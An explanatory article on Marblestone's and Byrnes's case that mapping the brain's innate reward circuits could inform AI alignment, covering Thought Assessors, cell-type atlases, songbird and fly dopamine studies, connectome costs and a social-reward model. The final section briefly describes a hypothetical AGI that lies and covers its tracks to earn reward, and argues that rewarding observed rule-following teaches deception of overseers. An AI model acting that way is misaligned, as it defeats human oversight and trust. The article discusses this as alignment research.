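# Neuroscience of the brain's innate reward functions as a bet for AI alignment

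## Marblestone's case that evolution built the brain's training signals

Animals are born with likes and dislikes. Food and warmth feel good to a human infant before it knows anything about either, pain feels bad, and these reactions shape what the infant learns. Some researchers call these innate likes and dislikes the brain's reward function, a term borrowed from AI, where it means a rule that scores what happens to an agent so that the agent learns to seek high scores.

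Adam Marblestone and Steven Byrnes think that working out the brain's reward function would help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, wants neuroscientists to map the circuits that train the rest of the brain. Byrnes, a former physicist who now works on AI safety, supplied most of the theory. He worries about what he calls brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AI of human-level generality that learns and plans by methods similar to the brain's. In the abstract of his book-length *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he writes that the source code of such an AI will have a slot for a reward function, that programmers can put whatever they like there, and that the wrong choice will produce an AI that doesn't care about people at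 all. Evolution gave humans a reward function that makes most of them care about one another, and Byrnes wants to know what it is.

The proposal is a bet that will succeed only if four conditions hold. Byrnes's account of the brain must be roughly correct, and experiments and brain maps must be able to test it and fill in the details. The lessons must also apply to machines, and researchers must learn them before engineers build the systems that need them.

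### The neglected ingredient

Marblestone sorts the components of a modern AI system into three categories. The architecture is the network's layout, such as how many layers it has and how they connect. The learning rule adjusts the connections after an error, usually by calculating how much each one contributed and changing it to reduce the error. The training signal determines what counts as an error. It is often a loss function, the measure of error that a learning system is trained to reduce.

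A large language model (LLM) is an AI trained first to predict text and then adjusted by further training. The first stage shows how simple a loss function can be. The loss at every position in the text is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.61 if it was 1%.

Rewards are also training signals, but they carry less information than correct answers. A learner that receives only a score has to find out by trial and error what would have scored better. This is usually much slower than learning from the correct answer, which lets the learner work out which way to change every connection.

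In his essay for the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone writes that AI has substantially mastered architectures and learning rules, while training signals remain "deeply underexplored". He made the case at length in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 30 December 2025). He said that machine learning researchers like mathematically simple loss functions, but that evolution did not favor simplicity. It may have given different brain areas different loss functions and switched them on at different stages of development, together forming a curriculum. He compared the result to a large amount of Python code.

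Marblestone has held a version of this view for a decade. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) proposed that the brain optimises cost functions (another name for loss functions), that these differ between brain areas and change as the animal develops, and that the optimisation happens inside an architecture already suited to the animal's problems. They argued that the cost functions need to vary because an infant gets a lot of raw sensory data but very little feedback on whether it has interpreted the data correctly. A general-purpose learner could find endless patterns in that data, and there is no reason to expect it to find the ones a human needs in the right order. Evolution could solve this by choosing what the learner is scored on at each stage. For instance, a face area might begin with a crude innate rule such as "two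 dots above a line". Once it can find faces, error signals from areas that handle social reward could train it to tell expressions apart. Marblestone and colleagues called this process internal bootstrapping.

The 2016 paper distinguished the animal's overall reward from the many cost functions that might train particular circuits, and treated overall reward as only one part of the explanation. Byrnes's theory, which Marblestone has since enthusiastically adopted, gives reward a more central role and adds a specific mechanism for linking innate signals to learned ideas.

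Marblestone told Patel that his diagnosis, that AI has neglected its training signals, was a personal hunch, and mentioned that he had not really worked on AI since language models took off. Patel suggested that artificial networks might instead lack good internal representations, so that what they learn from text, sound and video never mixes properly. Marblestone granted that this was possible, and pointed to work on vision systems whose architecture includes built-in assumptions about surfaces and objects, which might let them learn from less data. He said nobody knows what learning rule the cortex uses, so questions about architecture, learning rule and loss function are hard to separate. The case for studying reward can hold even if architecture and the learning rule also matter, but it is weaker if they account for most of what brains do well.

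### Two subsystems and Sutskever's puzzle

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The Learning Subsystem, which he estimates makes up more than 90% of the brain, learns from scratch and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts nearly blank, and its early output is of little use to the animal. The Steering Subsystem is the mostly innate remainder, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It produces reflexes, which must work from birth, and sends the reward and other training signals from which the Learning Subsystem learns.

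This division may explain how similar tissue comes to do different jobs. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other, although, as Marblestone notes in Asterisk, the learning parts of their brains have largely the same structure. On Byrnes's theory, the difference lies mainly in what each species finds rewarding. The rewards also have to come early, because an animal that learned only from whether it survived and reproduced would get no feedback until it had died or failed to mate. So evolution supplied intermediate rewards for eating and keeping warm, and also for play, exploration and bonding.

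The Learning Subsystem's most important product here is the world model, an agent's learned picture of how things work, which it uses to predict what will happen. An agent that learns from reward and plans with a world model is doing model-based reinforcement learning. A model-free learner repeats whatever has brought reward before, without a model of why it worked. Marblestone thinks the brain does both. Parts of the striatum and basal ganglia seem to choose among a limited set of actions in a model-free way, while the cortex builds a model that includes which events bring reward. An animal can use this model to evaluate a plan it has never tried.

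The arrangement leaves a gap between the two subsystems, which Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, described to Patel on an earlier episode of the podcast. Sutskever said he could easily see how genes make an animal want food that smells good. A smell is a chemical, and the genome can contain a recipe for connecting smell sensors to dopamine neurons. But people also care about their social standing, which the brain has to work out from a great deal of information because no sensor detects it. Sutskever knew of no good hypothesis for how evolution made people care about the result.

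Marblestone raised and rejected an idea of his own, that the genome might simply mark a location in the cortex and make activity there rewarding, since brain areas sit in roughly the same place in everyone. A fixed location would fail in people who lose half of their brain to surgery in childhood, because the areas that would have been in the missing half turn up in the other. It would also fail in people born blind because, as Patel added, other senses take over their visual cortex.

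Marblestone's example is shame. In the Asterisk essay, he imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. On the podcast, the scientist was Yann LeCun, the AI researcher, who might be listening and object that Marblestone had described his theory badly. The thought alone brings on embarrassment and a wish to hide. LeCun, podcasts and scientists did not exist when this reaction evolved, and the Steering Subsystem has no neurons that represent them. The puzzle is how these concepts, which exist only in the Learning Subsystem of someone who grew up in the modern world, set off an old, innate reaction.

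In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a chapter of his online series, Byrnes argues that the genome cannot wire the neurons representing an admired scientist to the shame circuit, because which neurons those are depends on what each person learns. The brain may learn the connection during life, but learning needs a training signal, and the theory has to specify where that signal comes from. Byrnes accepts that failing to find any explanation for the connection would count against his whole account, including the claim that the cortex learns from scratch.

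### How a Thought Assessor learns

His solution is a component he calls the Thought Assessor, which learns to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem. Marblestone used the example of a spider to explain it to Patel.

When something small and dark runs towards a child's arm, the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system in the brainstem, detects the movement, and neurons in or near the hypothalamus trigger a flinch. Evolution could wire this connection in advance because both ends of it are innate. The flinch may also count as negative reward, in which case the child will learn to avoid whatever led to it.

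Meanwhile, a Thought Assessor that predicts flinching receives signals from all over the child's world model. The flinch, when it comes, shows what the assessor should have predicted a moment earlier. Inputs that were active just before the flinch gain influence over the prediction, and inputs that don't help lose it. Neurons that represent spiders do help, so after enough encounters they can trigger the prediction by themselves, whether the child sees a spider, reads about one or walks into a shed known for them.

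The assessor then sends its prediction to the Steering Subsystem. The genome cannot identify the spider neurons, but it can specify what each assessor predicts and where the prediction goes. The innate circuit there receives only a number for how likely a flinch is, so it can respond to a spider without having a concept of one.

The Steering Subsystem computes reward from many such predictions, together with its own information about pain, hunger and the like. A prediction of "about to taste salt" can raise the reward when the body is short of salt, but makes little difference otherwise. Because the predictions respond to thoughts as well as events, the Steering Subsystem can score a plan before the person acts on it. When a child considers reaching into the woodpile and thinks of spiders, the flinch prediction rises, the thought scores badly, and the child doesn't reach in.

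Byrnes expects a brain to contain hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, for signals such as goosebumps, crying and fleeing. One of them predicts how good or bad a thought is overall. He places them mainly in what he calls the extended striatum. This includes part of the amygdala, which Marblestone named on the podcast.

A toy example, made up for illustration, shows the arithmetic. Suppose that an assessor has only two inputs: *x*₁ is 1 when the child sees a spider, and *x*₂ is 1 when someone says the word. Otherwise they are 0. The prediction is *p* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and both weights start at 0. After each encounter every weight changes by the rule

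*wᵢ* ← *wᵢ* + α(*f* − *p*)*xᵢ*

where *f* is the flinch signal, equal to 1 when the child flinches, and α is the learning rate, here 0.25. Three times, a spider appears, a parent says "spider" and the child flinches.

| Encounter | Prediction before the flinch | Error (*f* − *p*) | Each weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |

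Now the word alone yields a prediction of 0.4375, although the word has never caused a flinch.

The rule resembles a famous one from reinforcement learning, the reward prediction error:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *V*(*s*) is the total future reward that the agent expects from its present situation *s*, *r* is the reward it now receives, *V*(*s*′) is the reward it expects from the next situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts future reward. Both formulas subtract a prediction from a target. In the spider example, the target is an innate signal from outside the predictor. In the reward prediction error, the target includes the agent's own next estimate, so changes in expected reward can spread back to earlier and earlier moments. *V* also predicts only total reward, while Thought Assessors predict many separate signals.

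The toy model unlearns the fear too easily. If people now mention spiders and no flinch follows, *f* is 0 and the weight on the word shrinks by a quarter each time. Five harmless conversations would bring it down to about 0.10. Byrnes's fuller model avoids this because the Steering Subsystem treats the assessor's prediction as correct by default, so there is no error to learn from. It overrides the prediction only when it has independent evidence, such as a real spider or a long spell of fear in which nothing bad happens.

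Patel could see how a child learns to fear the sight of a spider, since the innate circuits supply the label. But he asked how the predictor could respond correctly to the sentence "there is a spider on your back" when no flinch had ever accompanied it.

Marblestone answered that the generalisation comes from the predictor's inputs. The Steering Subsystem works with its primitive senses, while the predictor draws on a world model full of abstract features, a single one of which can become active in many different situations. To adapt the toy example, let *x*₂ stand for the concept of a spider instead of the word, and suppose the child's world model activates the concept whenever the child sees a spider or hears of one. Three silent encounters now give the concept a weight of 0.4375. When someone later says "spider", the concept becomes active and the prediction is immediately 0.4375, even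 though the word and the flinch have never occurred together.

This answer is good but incomplete, because it relies mostly on the world model. The predictor generalises well only if the world model already groups spiders with talk of spiders, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the assessor will learn to respond to the concept that matters for fitness, spiders, rather than to the shed where they live.

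Explaining shame also requires a starting signal as good as the skittering shape. Marblestone suggests that the Steering Subsystem has innate rules of thumb for friendliness and social status, helped by its ability to detect faces, and that Thought Assessors learn to predict those. He does not spell out the rules. Byrnes gives a more complete account of a simpler social instinct, the way newly hatched geese fix on a mother. In his sketch, the gosling's innate visual system looks for anything roughly mother-like between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. When it finds a candidate, it trains a "mother" assessor on whatever the bird is seeing, and then the training stops permanently. The assessor then responds to one particular goose, or to a boot if it was trained on a boot, and the Steering Subsystem rewards the gosling for staying near it. Byrnes says that he has not read the imprinting literature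 closely enough to know whether this is right. His sketch does show that a crude detector and a learned predictor are enough, in principle, to make an animal care about an individual its genes could not describe, but an equally concrete account of shame would have to specify the detector.

### Why a small genome could hold it

The theory also bears on the old question of how so little DNA can build a mind. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each carrying 2 bits, for a total of roughly 750 megabytes. Patel put the figure at 3 gigabytes on the podcast, which is the file size if each base is stored as a full byte. Only some of the genome concerns the brain. Marblestone pointed out that much of it keeps cells alive, and that humans share a good deal of that part with yeast. Byrnes guesses that an adult's world model alone would take up several gigabytes, which would be too large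 for the genome to contain.

The genome's small size complicates the comparison between evolution and the training of an LLM, which fills in billions of numerical weights before anyone uses the model. Evolution had no room to pass on so much. A common reply is that it passed on general settings, such as the number of layers and how they connect. Patel suggested that Marblestone's view completes this reply by adding that evolution also found a good reward function, and that reward functions are short. A rule might take one line of Python, and a thousand lines of 80 characters would take up 80 kilobytes, about a ten-thousandth of the genome. Marblestone and colleagues made a similar point in 2016, writing that it may be much easier, biologically, to specify a cost function from which the brain quickly learns a solution than to specify the solution itself.

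The Learning Subsystem need not take up much room in the genome either, because its structure repeats. Marblestone compared it to the code for an eight-layer network, which is hardly longer than the code for a three-layer one. Thought Assessors further reduce what the genome must specify. It has to list the signals worth predicting and supply a rough detector for each, and learning extends them to things like podcasts and professors. This compactness might also help explain why the human brain grew so quickly in evolutionary terms. If new social instincts made learning from other people more useful, a larger cortex became more useful too, and enlarging the existing cortex may have taken relatively few genetic changes. Marblestone leans somewhat towards this view but doesn't rule out that the human cortex improved in other ways.

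Patel was not fully satisfied, because a rule like "if a spider approaches, flinch" fits on one line only if something else has already recognized the spider. The Steering Subsystem needs its own visual system, and the circuits for fear, love and the rest all have to connect to it. Marblestone agreed that this was complicated and added that the subsystem also needs hearing, touch and navigation. He concluded that much of the genetic information for building the brain probably specifies the wiring of the Steering Subsystem. Patel asked how many bases that takes, and Marblestone did not know. The genome is large enough to hold a rich reward function, but it could just as easily hold a simple one, and Marblestone looks to counts of cell types for evidence of which one evolution built.

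## Evidence for the theory and what brain maps could add

Marblestone counts cell types because he thinks innate wiring depends on them. When Patel asked why each reward rule should need its own kind of cell, he answered that a neuron that must connect to a particular partner without learning needs a way to recognise it, most likely through receptors and other proteins that the two cells carry. A brain with many innate circuits therefore needs many kinds of cell. The cortex can have fewer, because most of what matters there happens through learning, which changes the connections within a repeating layout. So if the theory is right, the hypothalamus and brainstem should have more cell types than the cortex, although they are much smaller.

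### Cell types in the mouse brain

In mice, the four brain regions with the most varied cell types are all in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which belong to Byrnes's Steering Subsystem. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, measured which genes were active in about 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 places in the brains of 55 mice. They sorted the nuclei into groups and kept splitting the groups as long as at least three marker genes distinguished the parts. This gave 4,998 clusters, 97% of them neurons. They then measured gene activity across thin sections of another mouse's brain to locate each type, and counted how many types it takes to account for 95% of the mapped spots in each region. The midbrain had the highest count, followed by the hypothalamus and the other two parts of the brainstem, the pons and the medulla.

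But a cluster is only a pattern of gene activity. The brainstem and hypothalamus also control breathing, body temperature and eye movements, which would need plenty of special-purpose wiring even in an animal with a very simple reward function. Langlieb and colleagues found only 13 clusters of dopamine neurons, the cells that carry the best-known reward signal. The reward function could still be complicated, because many kinds of cell could feed into a few kinds of dopamine neuron, and other chemicals could carry training signals too. Marblestone told Patel that the Steering Subsystem has thousands of odd cell types, and suggested that one might serve the spider flinch and another the expectation of salt. The atlas supports his claim about the number of cell types, which is good evidence that evolution put a lot of detail into the Steering Subsystem but much weaker evidence that the detail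 consists of reward rules.

### A circuit for loneliness

Finding out what a group of cells does requires switching it on and off. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard did this for a social drive in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman and colleagues, 2025). The team separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days, then observed them for the first ten minutes after they met again. The longer the mice had been alone, the more time they spent in contact. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days.

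Recordings from the medial preoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus, revealed one set of neurons that was active when a mouse was isolated and went quiet when a companion arrived. Another set did the reverse. When researchers used light to activate the isolation neurons in mice that already lived in a group, those mice sought out more company. Mice also avoided a chamber where the light came on, so the activity seems to be unpleasant. Silencing the same neurons made isolated mice less eager for contact.

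Byrnes's theory needs circuits like these, in which the hypothalamus detects a social condition and produces something like negative reward. Genes seem to set the strength of the drive, since the six strains of mice that Liu and colleagues compared differed widely in how strongly they reacted to isolation. But the mice used touch to judge whether they had company, and the genome can connect a touch sensor directly. The results can therefore be explained without a Thought Assessor, and they do not resolve Sutskever's puzzle, because a person can feel less lonely after reading a letter, which no innate sensor detects.

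### Dopamine in songbirds and flies

Birdsong is a closer match to the puzzle because the bird has to learn the standard of success. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song and practises until his own matches it. No note is good or bad in itself, so any reward has to come from comparing what he sang with what he remembers.

Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, made birds think that they had sung badly. A little under half the times a bird sang a chosen syllable, they played a 50-millisecond snippet of song-like sound over it. They recorded 125 neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region rich in dopamine cells, and 17 of them tracked the errors. On average, these neurons fired 75% less just after a distortion. When the syllable was left undistorted, they fired 77% more at the moment the distortion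 would have come. This increase was 67% for a syllable that the researchers distorted half the time and 22% for one they distorted a fifth of the time. A reward prediction error should behave this way, since a good result is more surprising to a bird that expected a bad one. The neurons did not react when the birds heard the same sounds without singing, so they were not just responding to an unpleasant noise.

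The error signal also goes to a particular place, Area X, which is the part of the striatum that specialises in song. Gadagkar and colleagues traced 14 neurons to Area X, and 13 of them carried the signal. In *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023) measured dopamine release in Area X and in a nearby area with no specialised role in song. They found the error signal in all 19 recordings from Area X but in only 2 of 9 from the other area.

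These error signals shrink when the male bird sings to a female, from an average score of 7.4 when he is alone to 3.4 when she is present. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that the bird's brain suppresses them. If the female calls during the song, her call triggers a burst of dopamine in Area X, while recorded calls had no reliable effect. The same pathway can therefore reward accuracy at one moment and a female's response at another, which fits Marblestone's idea of training signals that depend on elaborate calculation.

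He goes further and suggests that the bird has something like a Thought Assessor for matching its tutor's song. This is harder to support, because a Thought Assessor learns by predicting an innate signal, and no innate circuit contains a particular tutor's song. Gadagkar and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how the brain constructs the error signal. The question was still open in 2025, when *Correctness is its own reward* looked at how a bird might build its own reward function. The distortion experiments also used adults, as Kasdin, Duffy and Gadagkar (2025) point out, and adult birds have already learned their songs.

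The fruit fly offers the closest known match to a Thought Assessor. Marblestone mentions about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which is the number that Aso, Hattori and colleagues (2014), in *The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body*, found in the fly's centre for learned associations. (The number does not cover the whole brain, and it came from screening 7,000 genetic lines of flies, each with different neurons labelled, rather than from a wiring map.)

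About 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells represent smells in the fly's mushroom body. Each takes input from roughly six smell channels, chosen more or less at random and differently in each fly, so the genome cannot specify in advance which Kenyon cells will respond to a rotting banana, just as it cannot specify which neurons in a human brain will represent an admired scientist. The Kenyon cells' fibres run through 15 compartments, each with its own output neurons, and each kind of dopamine neuron reaches only one or two compartments. When the fly tastes sugar or gets a shock, dopamine alters the connections between the Kenyon cells that were just active and the output neurons in the compartments where it is released. Afterwards, the smell alone changes how the fly behaves. The genome thus determines the teaching signal and where the output goes, but not what the inputs mean, much as Byrnes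 proposes for the human brain.

However, smells are very different from ideas like reputation, so these findings in flies don't show that mammals do the same with abstract thoughts. Fly research also shows that counting cell types can miss a lot. Otto, Pleijzier and colleagues (2020), in *Input Connectivity Reveals Additional Heterogeneity of Dopaminergic Reinforcement in Drosophila*, used electron microscope images to trace the 20 dopamine neurons that serve one compartment. They found five subtypes with different inputs. Three cells received direct feedback from an output neuron of the mushroom body. Behavioural tests linked these cells to revising old memories and others to learning about sugar. The 13 dopamine clusters in the mouse could contain similar subtypes, which researchers would find only by tracing the connections.

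### Two objections from neuroscience

György Buzsáki, a neuroscientist at New York University, thinks his field uses the wrong vocabulary. In *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* (2020), he complains that neuroscientists took terms such as "memory" from everyday psychology, assumed that each names a real thing with clear boundaries, and searched for its location in the brain. He would instead start from the brain and derive the categories from it. Marblestone told Patel that Buzsáki feels the same way about concepts from AI. If he is right, "reward function" and "Thought Assessor" may be no better than the terms he wants to replace.

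Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, reply that Buzsáki is too pessimistic and that research should not put the brain's hardware first. Marblestone would fund both approaches but expects the one that borrows from AI to do better. He points out that artificial networks trained to classify pictures predict activity in the visual system better than other models do, and that dopamine neurons behave much as reinforcement learning theory says they should. Patel had noticed that neuroscientists tend to find in the brain whatever AI researchers have just invented, which could mean that they see only what they already have concepts for. The songbird experiments answer this worry well, because the theory predicted extra firing at the moment when a likely distortion did not occur, and the recordings could easily have shown none.

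Byrnes's account of social feelings is more open to criticism because words like "shame" and "friendliness" come from the everyday psychology that Buzsáki distrusts. Byrnes does not expect the brain's innate circuits to match English emotion words one for one. That makes his theory more plausible but harder to test, since nobody can say in advance which circuits to look for. In Asterisk, Marblestone himself calls the theory "far from validated in its details."

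Another objection is to the division into two subsystems. *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (Cesario et al., 2020) argues against the belief, still common in psychology textbooks, that evolution added new brain structures on top of old ones and that the new ones gave animals more complex abilities. Neurobiologists abandoned this idea long ago. Marblestone opens himself to the same criticism when he tells Patel that the cortex sits on top of a "lizard brain".

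In *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, another chapter of his series, Byrnes agrees that the old theory is rubbish and admits that his own resembles it. But he divides the brain by whether a part learns from scratch, not by its age. He thinks that the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had simple versions of both subsystems, and that the fly's mushroom body may share an origin with the human cortex. The proportions have since changed. The telencephalon, which roughly corresponds to the cortex and the extended striatum, takes up 22% of a frog's brain, 51% of a chicken's, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 87% of a human's.

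This answers the evolutionary objection, but the theory could still be separating the learner from the Steering Subsystem too sharply. Marblestone accepts that the Steering Subsystem changes somewhat with experience. It would be a more serious problem if the cortex contained a lot of innate, specialised wiring, because some of what the theory attributes to reward would then be built into the learner. Nobody has compared the wiring of different cortical areas thoroughly enough to know.

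### What a connectome records

Marblestone wants to answer questions like this with a connectome, a map of which neurons in a brain connect to which. The usual method is to cut the tissue into very thin slices and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Cell membranes scatter electrons strongly, so the outlines of neurons stand out and researchers can trace them from slice to slice. In *A connectome of a learning and memory center*, Takemura, Aso and colleagues (2017) used a variant in which an ion beam shaves down a block of tissue while the microscope photographs the exposed face. They reconstructed all 983 neurons in three compartments of the fly's mushroom body, along with their connections, from images with a resolution of 8 nanometres.

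The images show little about molecules, however. Two connections can look alike but use different chemicals. E11 Bio, a nonprofit set up by Marblestone's Convergent Research, is developing an alternative that uses light. Light doesn't damage the tissue as electrons do, so researchers can wash it, stain it for one set of molecules and then look for others. The result would be what Marblestone calls a molecularly annotated connectome, a map of the wiring that also records each neuron's type and the molecules at its connections.

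Even this would leave out the strength of each connection and what the neurons were doing while the animal was alive. Marblestone suggests recording activity in some brains and training a model to predict it from structure. He also raises more basic questions, such as how many kinds of dopamine signal and other steering signals there are, whether the prefrontal cortex connects to hearing areas in the same way as to visual ones, and how the steering circuits of a mouse differ from those of a shrew or a small primate with different social habits. Researchers could answer each question with separate experiments, but he thinks that would take far too long.

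The species comparison could be the most useful for finding social drives, but there is little data for it. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* covered the monkey's neocortex well but sampled only small portions of its hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes expects the social drives to be.

### Whether wiring reveals an algorithm

Patel doubted that a map of a brain's connections would explain much. Researchers can already read every weight in an LLM, but they still have no good explanation of why it is intelligent. They know its architecture and loss function because people chose them, not because anyone worked them out from the weights.

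Marblestone answered with an argument from Konrad Kording and Timothy Lillicrap about what it would mean to understand a neural network. A network that learns to predict something as complicated as stock prices may have inner workings too complicated for anyone to summarise. But someone can still describe briefly how it came to be that way, in terms of its architecture, learning rule, training data and loss function. Marblestone said the goal should be a description of this kind for the brain, which wouldn't require knowing how the cortex represents the Golden Gate Bridge.

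He would begin with a list of candidate algorithms from AI and use the connectome as a very large set of constraints on them. For example, one candidate might need a detailed error signal to travel back to every neuron, while another might need only a single signal broadcast to a whole area. These would require different feedback wiring, so a map might rule one of them out. Several candidates might still fit the map, because a connectome shows connections at one moment and not how they change, which is what a learning rule describes.

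Kording's own work gives a reason for caution. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Kording simulated an old computer chip running three video games and studied it with the standard methods of neuroscience. When they disabled transistors one by one, they found some that stopped only Donkey Kong, although those transistors do routine jobs for any program. They had a complete wiring diagram and could record from every transistor, but their analyses did not reveal how the chip is organised. An engineer who knows what an adder looks like can find the adders in the same diagram. Marblestone hopes that ideas from AI will put neuroscientists in the engineer's position, but this will work only if those ideas include something close to the brain's real algorithm.

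The Steering Subsystem ought to be easier to understand from a wiring map than the cortex. A connection that the genome specifies is part of the innate rule itself, whereas a connection in the cortex may only reflect something the animal learned. The worm *C. elegans* is a fair test, since it has only 302 neurons and their wiring is much the same in every individual. John White and colleagues published the full map in 1986. Biologists had already worked out how the worm backs away from a touch by using parts of the wiring and killing single cells with a laser, but even the full map did not let them derive its behaviour in general.

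Francesco Randi and colleagues found part of the reason in 2023, when they stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and watched how the others responded. The responses often differed from what researchers would expect from the wiring, partly because neurons also release peptides that act on cells they aren't directly connected to. The hypothalamus also relies heavily on peptides. E11's molecular labels could supply some of what the worm's map lacked, which is a stronger argument for the optical method than its price. Researchers would still need experiments like those on the lonely mice to find out what each circuit does.

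### What the maps would cost

The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that the first connectome of a whole mouse brain would cost several billion dollars, according to Marblestone. He told Patel in December 2025 that E11 and others were trying to bring this down to the low tens of millions. His model is the Human Genome Project. The first human genome cost about $3 billion, and companies competing for public money then cut the price about a million-fold in ten years, mainly by reading huge numbers of DNA fragments at once. Brain mapping has not yet had a similar drop in cost, and E11's figure is a target set by people with a stake in the technology.

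A human brain is about 1,000 times larger than a mouse's. If mapping a mouse brain cost $10 million to $30 million, and the cost rose in proportion to brain size, mapping a human brain would cost $10 billion to $30 billion.

Marblestone doubts that researchers need to map every neuron in the human brain. He would map a whole mouse brain, the human Steering Subsystem alone, and the whole brains of several other mammals with different social instincts. Byrnes estimates that the Steering Subsystem is less than a tenth of the human brain, so by the same scaling, mapping it would cost no more than $1 billion to $3 billion. Marblestone thinks a focused effort could make real progress for between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars. But a map of the human Steering Subsystem alone would omit most of the Thought Assessors, which Byrnes places in the Learning Subsystem. It would show where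 their signals arrive, and researchers would have to study the rest of the loop in animals.

Philanthropists had paid for E11's work up to the time Marblestone spoke to Patel. He hoped that a new National Science Foundation programme called Tech Labs might help pay for mapping the mouse brain, and he had heard rumours of companies forming around connectomics. He had approached AI companies seven or eight years earlier and found little interest.

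## Whether human social drives could make an AI safe

Funding brain maps is a good use of safety money only if the drives they reveal would do some good in an AI. Byrnes thinks they might. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he imagines that researchers have built a brain-like AGI and ask him what reward function to use. Their AI is very capable but doesn't care about people, and it lies and covers its tracks whenever that earns more reward.

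The obvious reward functions would not fix this. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes argues that if researchers rewarded an AI whenever they noticed it following a rule, it would learn to want them to notice it following rules, which would give it a reason to deceive them. But some people are honest when nobody is watching, which he takes as evidence that some reward function can produce kindness. He reasons that if humans can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like AI should be able to as well, and that if humans can't, no plan will work.

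This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody has observed human drives without a human body, a childhood and a society. Byrnes accepts that the same drives might produce different behaviour in an AI.

Marblestone told Patel about a related claim by Byrnes, that intelligence needs far fewer innate drives than ethics does. Understanding the world helps an agent pursue almost any goal, so it will want to learn even if no one rewards it for learning. Caring about other people has no such general use, so developers could leave out every social drive and still get an impressive system.

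Copying human social drives is one of two plans that Byrnes has considered. The other is to let an AI learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, make those concepts rewarding, and hope that it still values them as its understanding grows. He is much more pessimistic about the second plan.

### One circuit, four rewards

Byrnes proposed a mechanism for human social drives in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). For example, a woman who has scratched a friend's car might be tempted to blame a stranger as she sits alone, picturing their conversation.

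Her brainstem has innate detectors for faces, voices and other signs of a person. These detectors switch on a signal in her Steering Subsystem that means roughly "thinking of a person". A Thought Assessor has learned to predict this signal, just as another learned to predict the flinch at a spider, so picturing her friend is enough to switch it on.

The signal briefly draws her attention away from her own bodily feelings. She is imagining that her friend has just discovered the lie and is upset, and for a fraction of a second the concepts of feelings in her world model represent his feelings. Another Thought Assessor has learned over years which of these concepts go with her own displeasure, and it now responds to his. It doesn't learn from such moments. If it did, it would gradually stop responding to other people's feelings, because she herself is not in pain.

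The Steering Subsystem combines this prediction with two other quantities. One is an innate setting for whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. The other is her physiological arousal, which reflects how much the encounter matters to her. Byrnes presents the circuit in diagrams, but a simplified version for the moments when she is thinking of a person would be

reward = *f* × *a* × *p*

where *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, *a* is arousal, and *p* is the other person's apparent pleasure, which is negative if they seem unhappy. With made-up values of *f* = 0.8, *a* = 0.5 and *p* = −0.5, the reward is −0.2, and the plan to lie becomes less attractive before she has said a word. If the car's owner were an enemy, with *f* = −0.8, his distress would give her a reward of +0.2.

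In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divided the circuit's output into four rewards, depending on whether the other person is a friend and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

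The right-hand column needs no extra machinery. The innate detectors respond especially strongly when someone makes eye contact or says hello, and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about you. A circuit that responds to other people's pleasure will therefore often reward you for pleasing them, and you learn to want their good opinion.

Sympathy alone might have led the woman to lie about the car, since the friend would probably be happier not knowing who did it. Approval Reward works against the lie because she imagines what he would think of a liar. Byrnes suspects most people get small rewards of this kind thousands of times a day, often just from imagining how they look to someone they admire. Over the years these rewards build up into pride in being an honest person, which can last even when nobody would find out about a lie.

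Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictors, but calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative and oversimplified. A 2026 preprint version still presents the theory as a sketch. The animal evidence he cites is suggestive at best. Bartal and colleagues found in 2014 that rats free trapped companions only if they feel friendly towards them, but Byrnes points out that a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He also predicts that people with naturally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, tend to care more about status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked this.

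Byrnes's best guess is that the "thinking of a person" signal is in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus, where Dulac's laboratory found the loneliness neurons. That would make it a good place to look. But the loneliness circuit is the best studied of its kind, and Byrnes sees no use for loneliness itself in AI alignment.

### Keeping only the wanted drives

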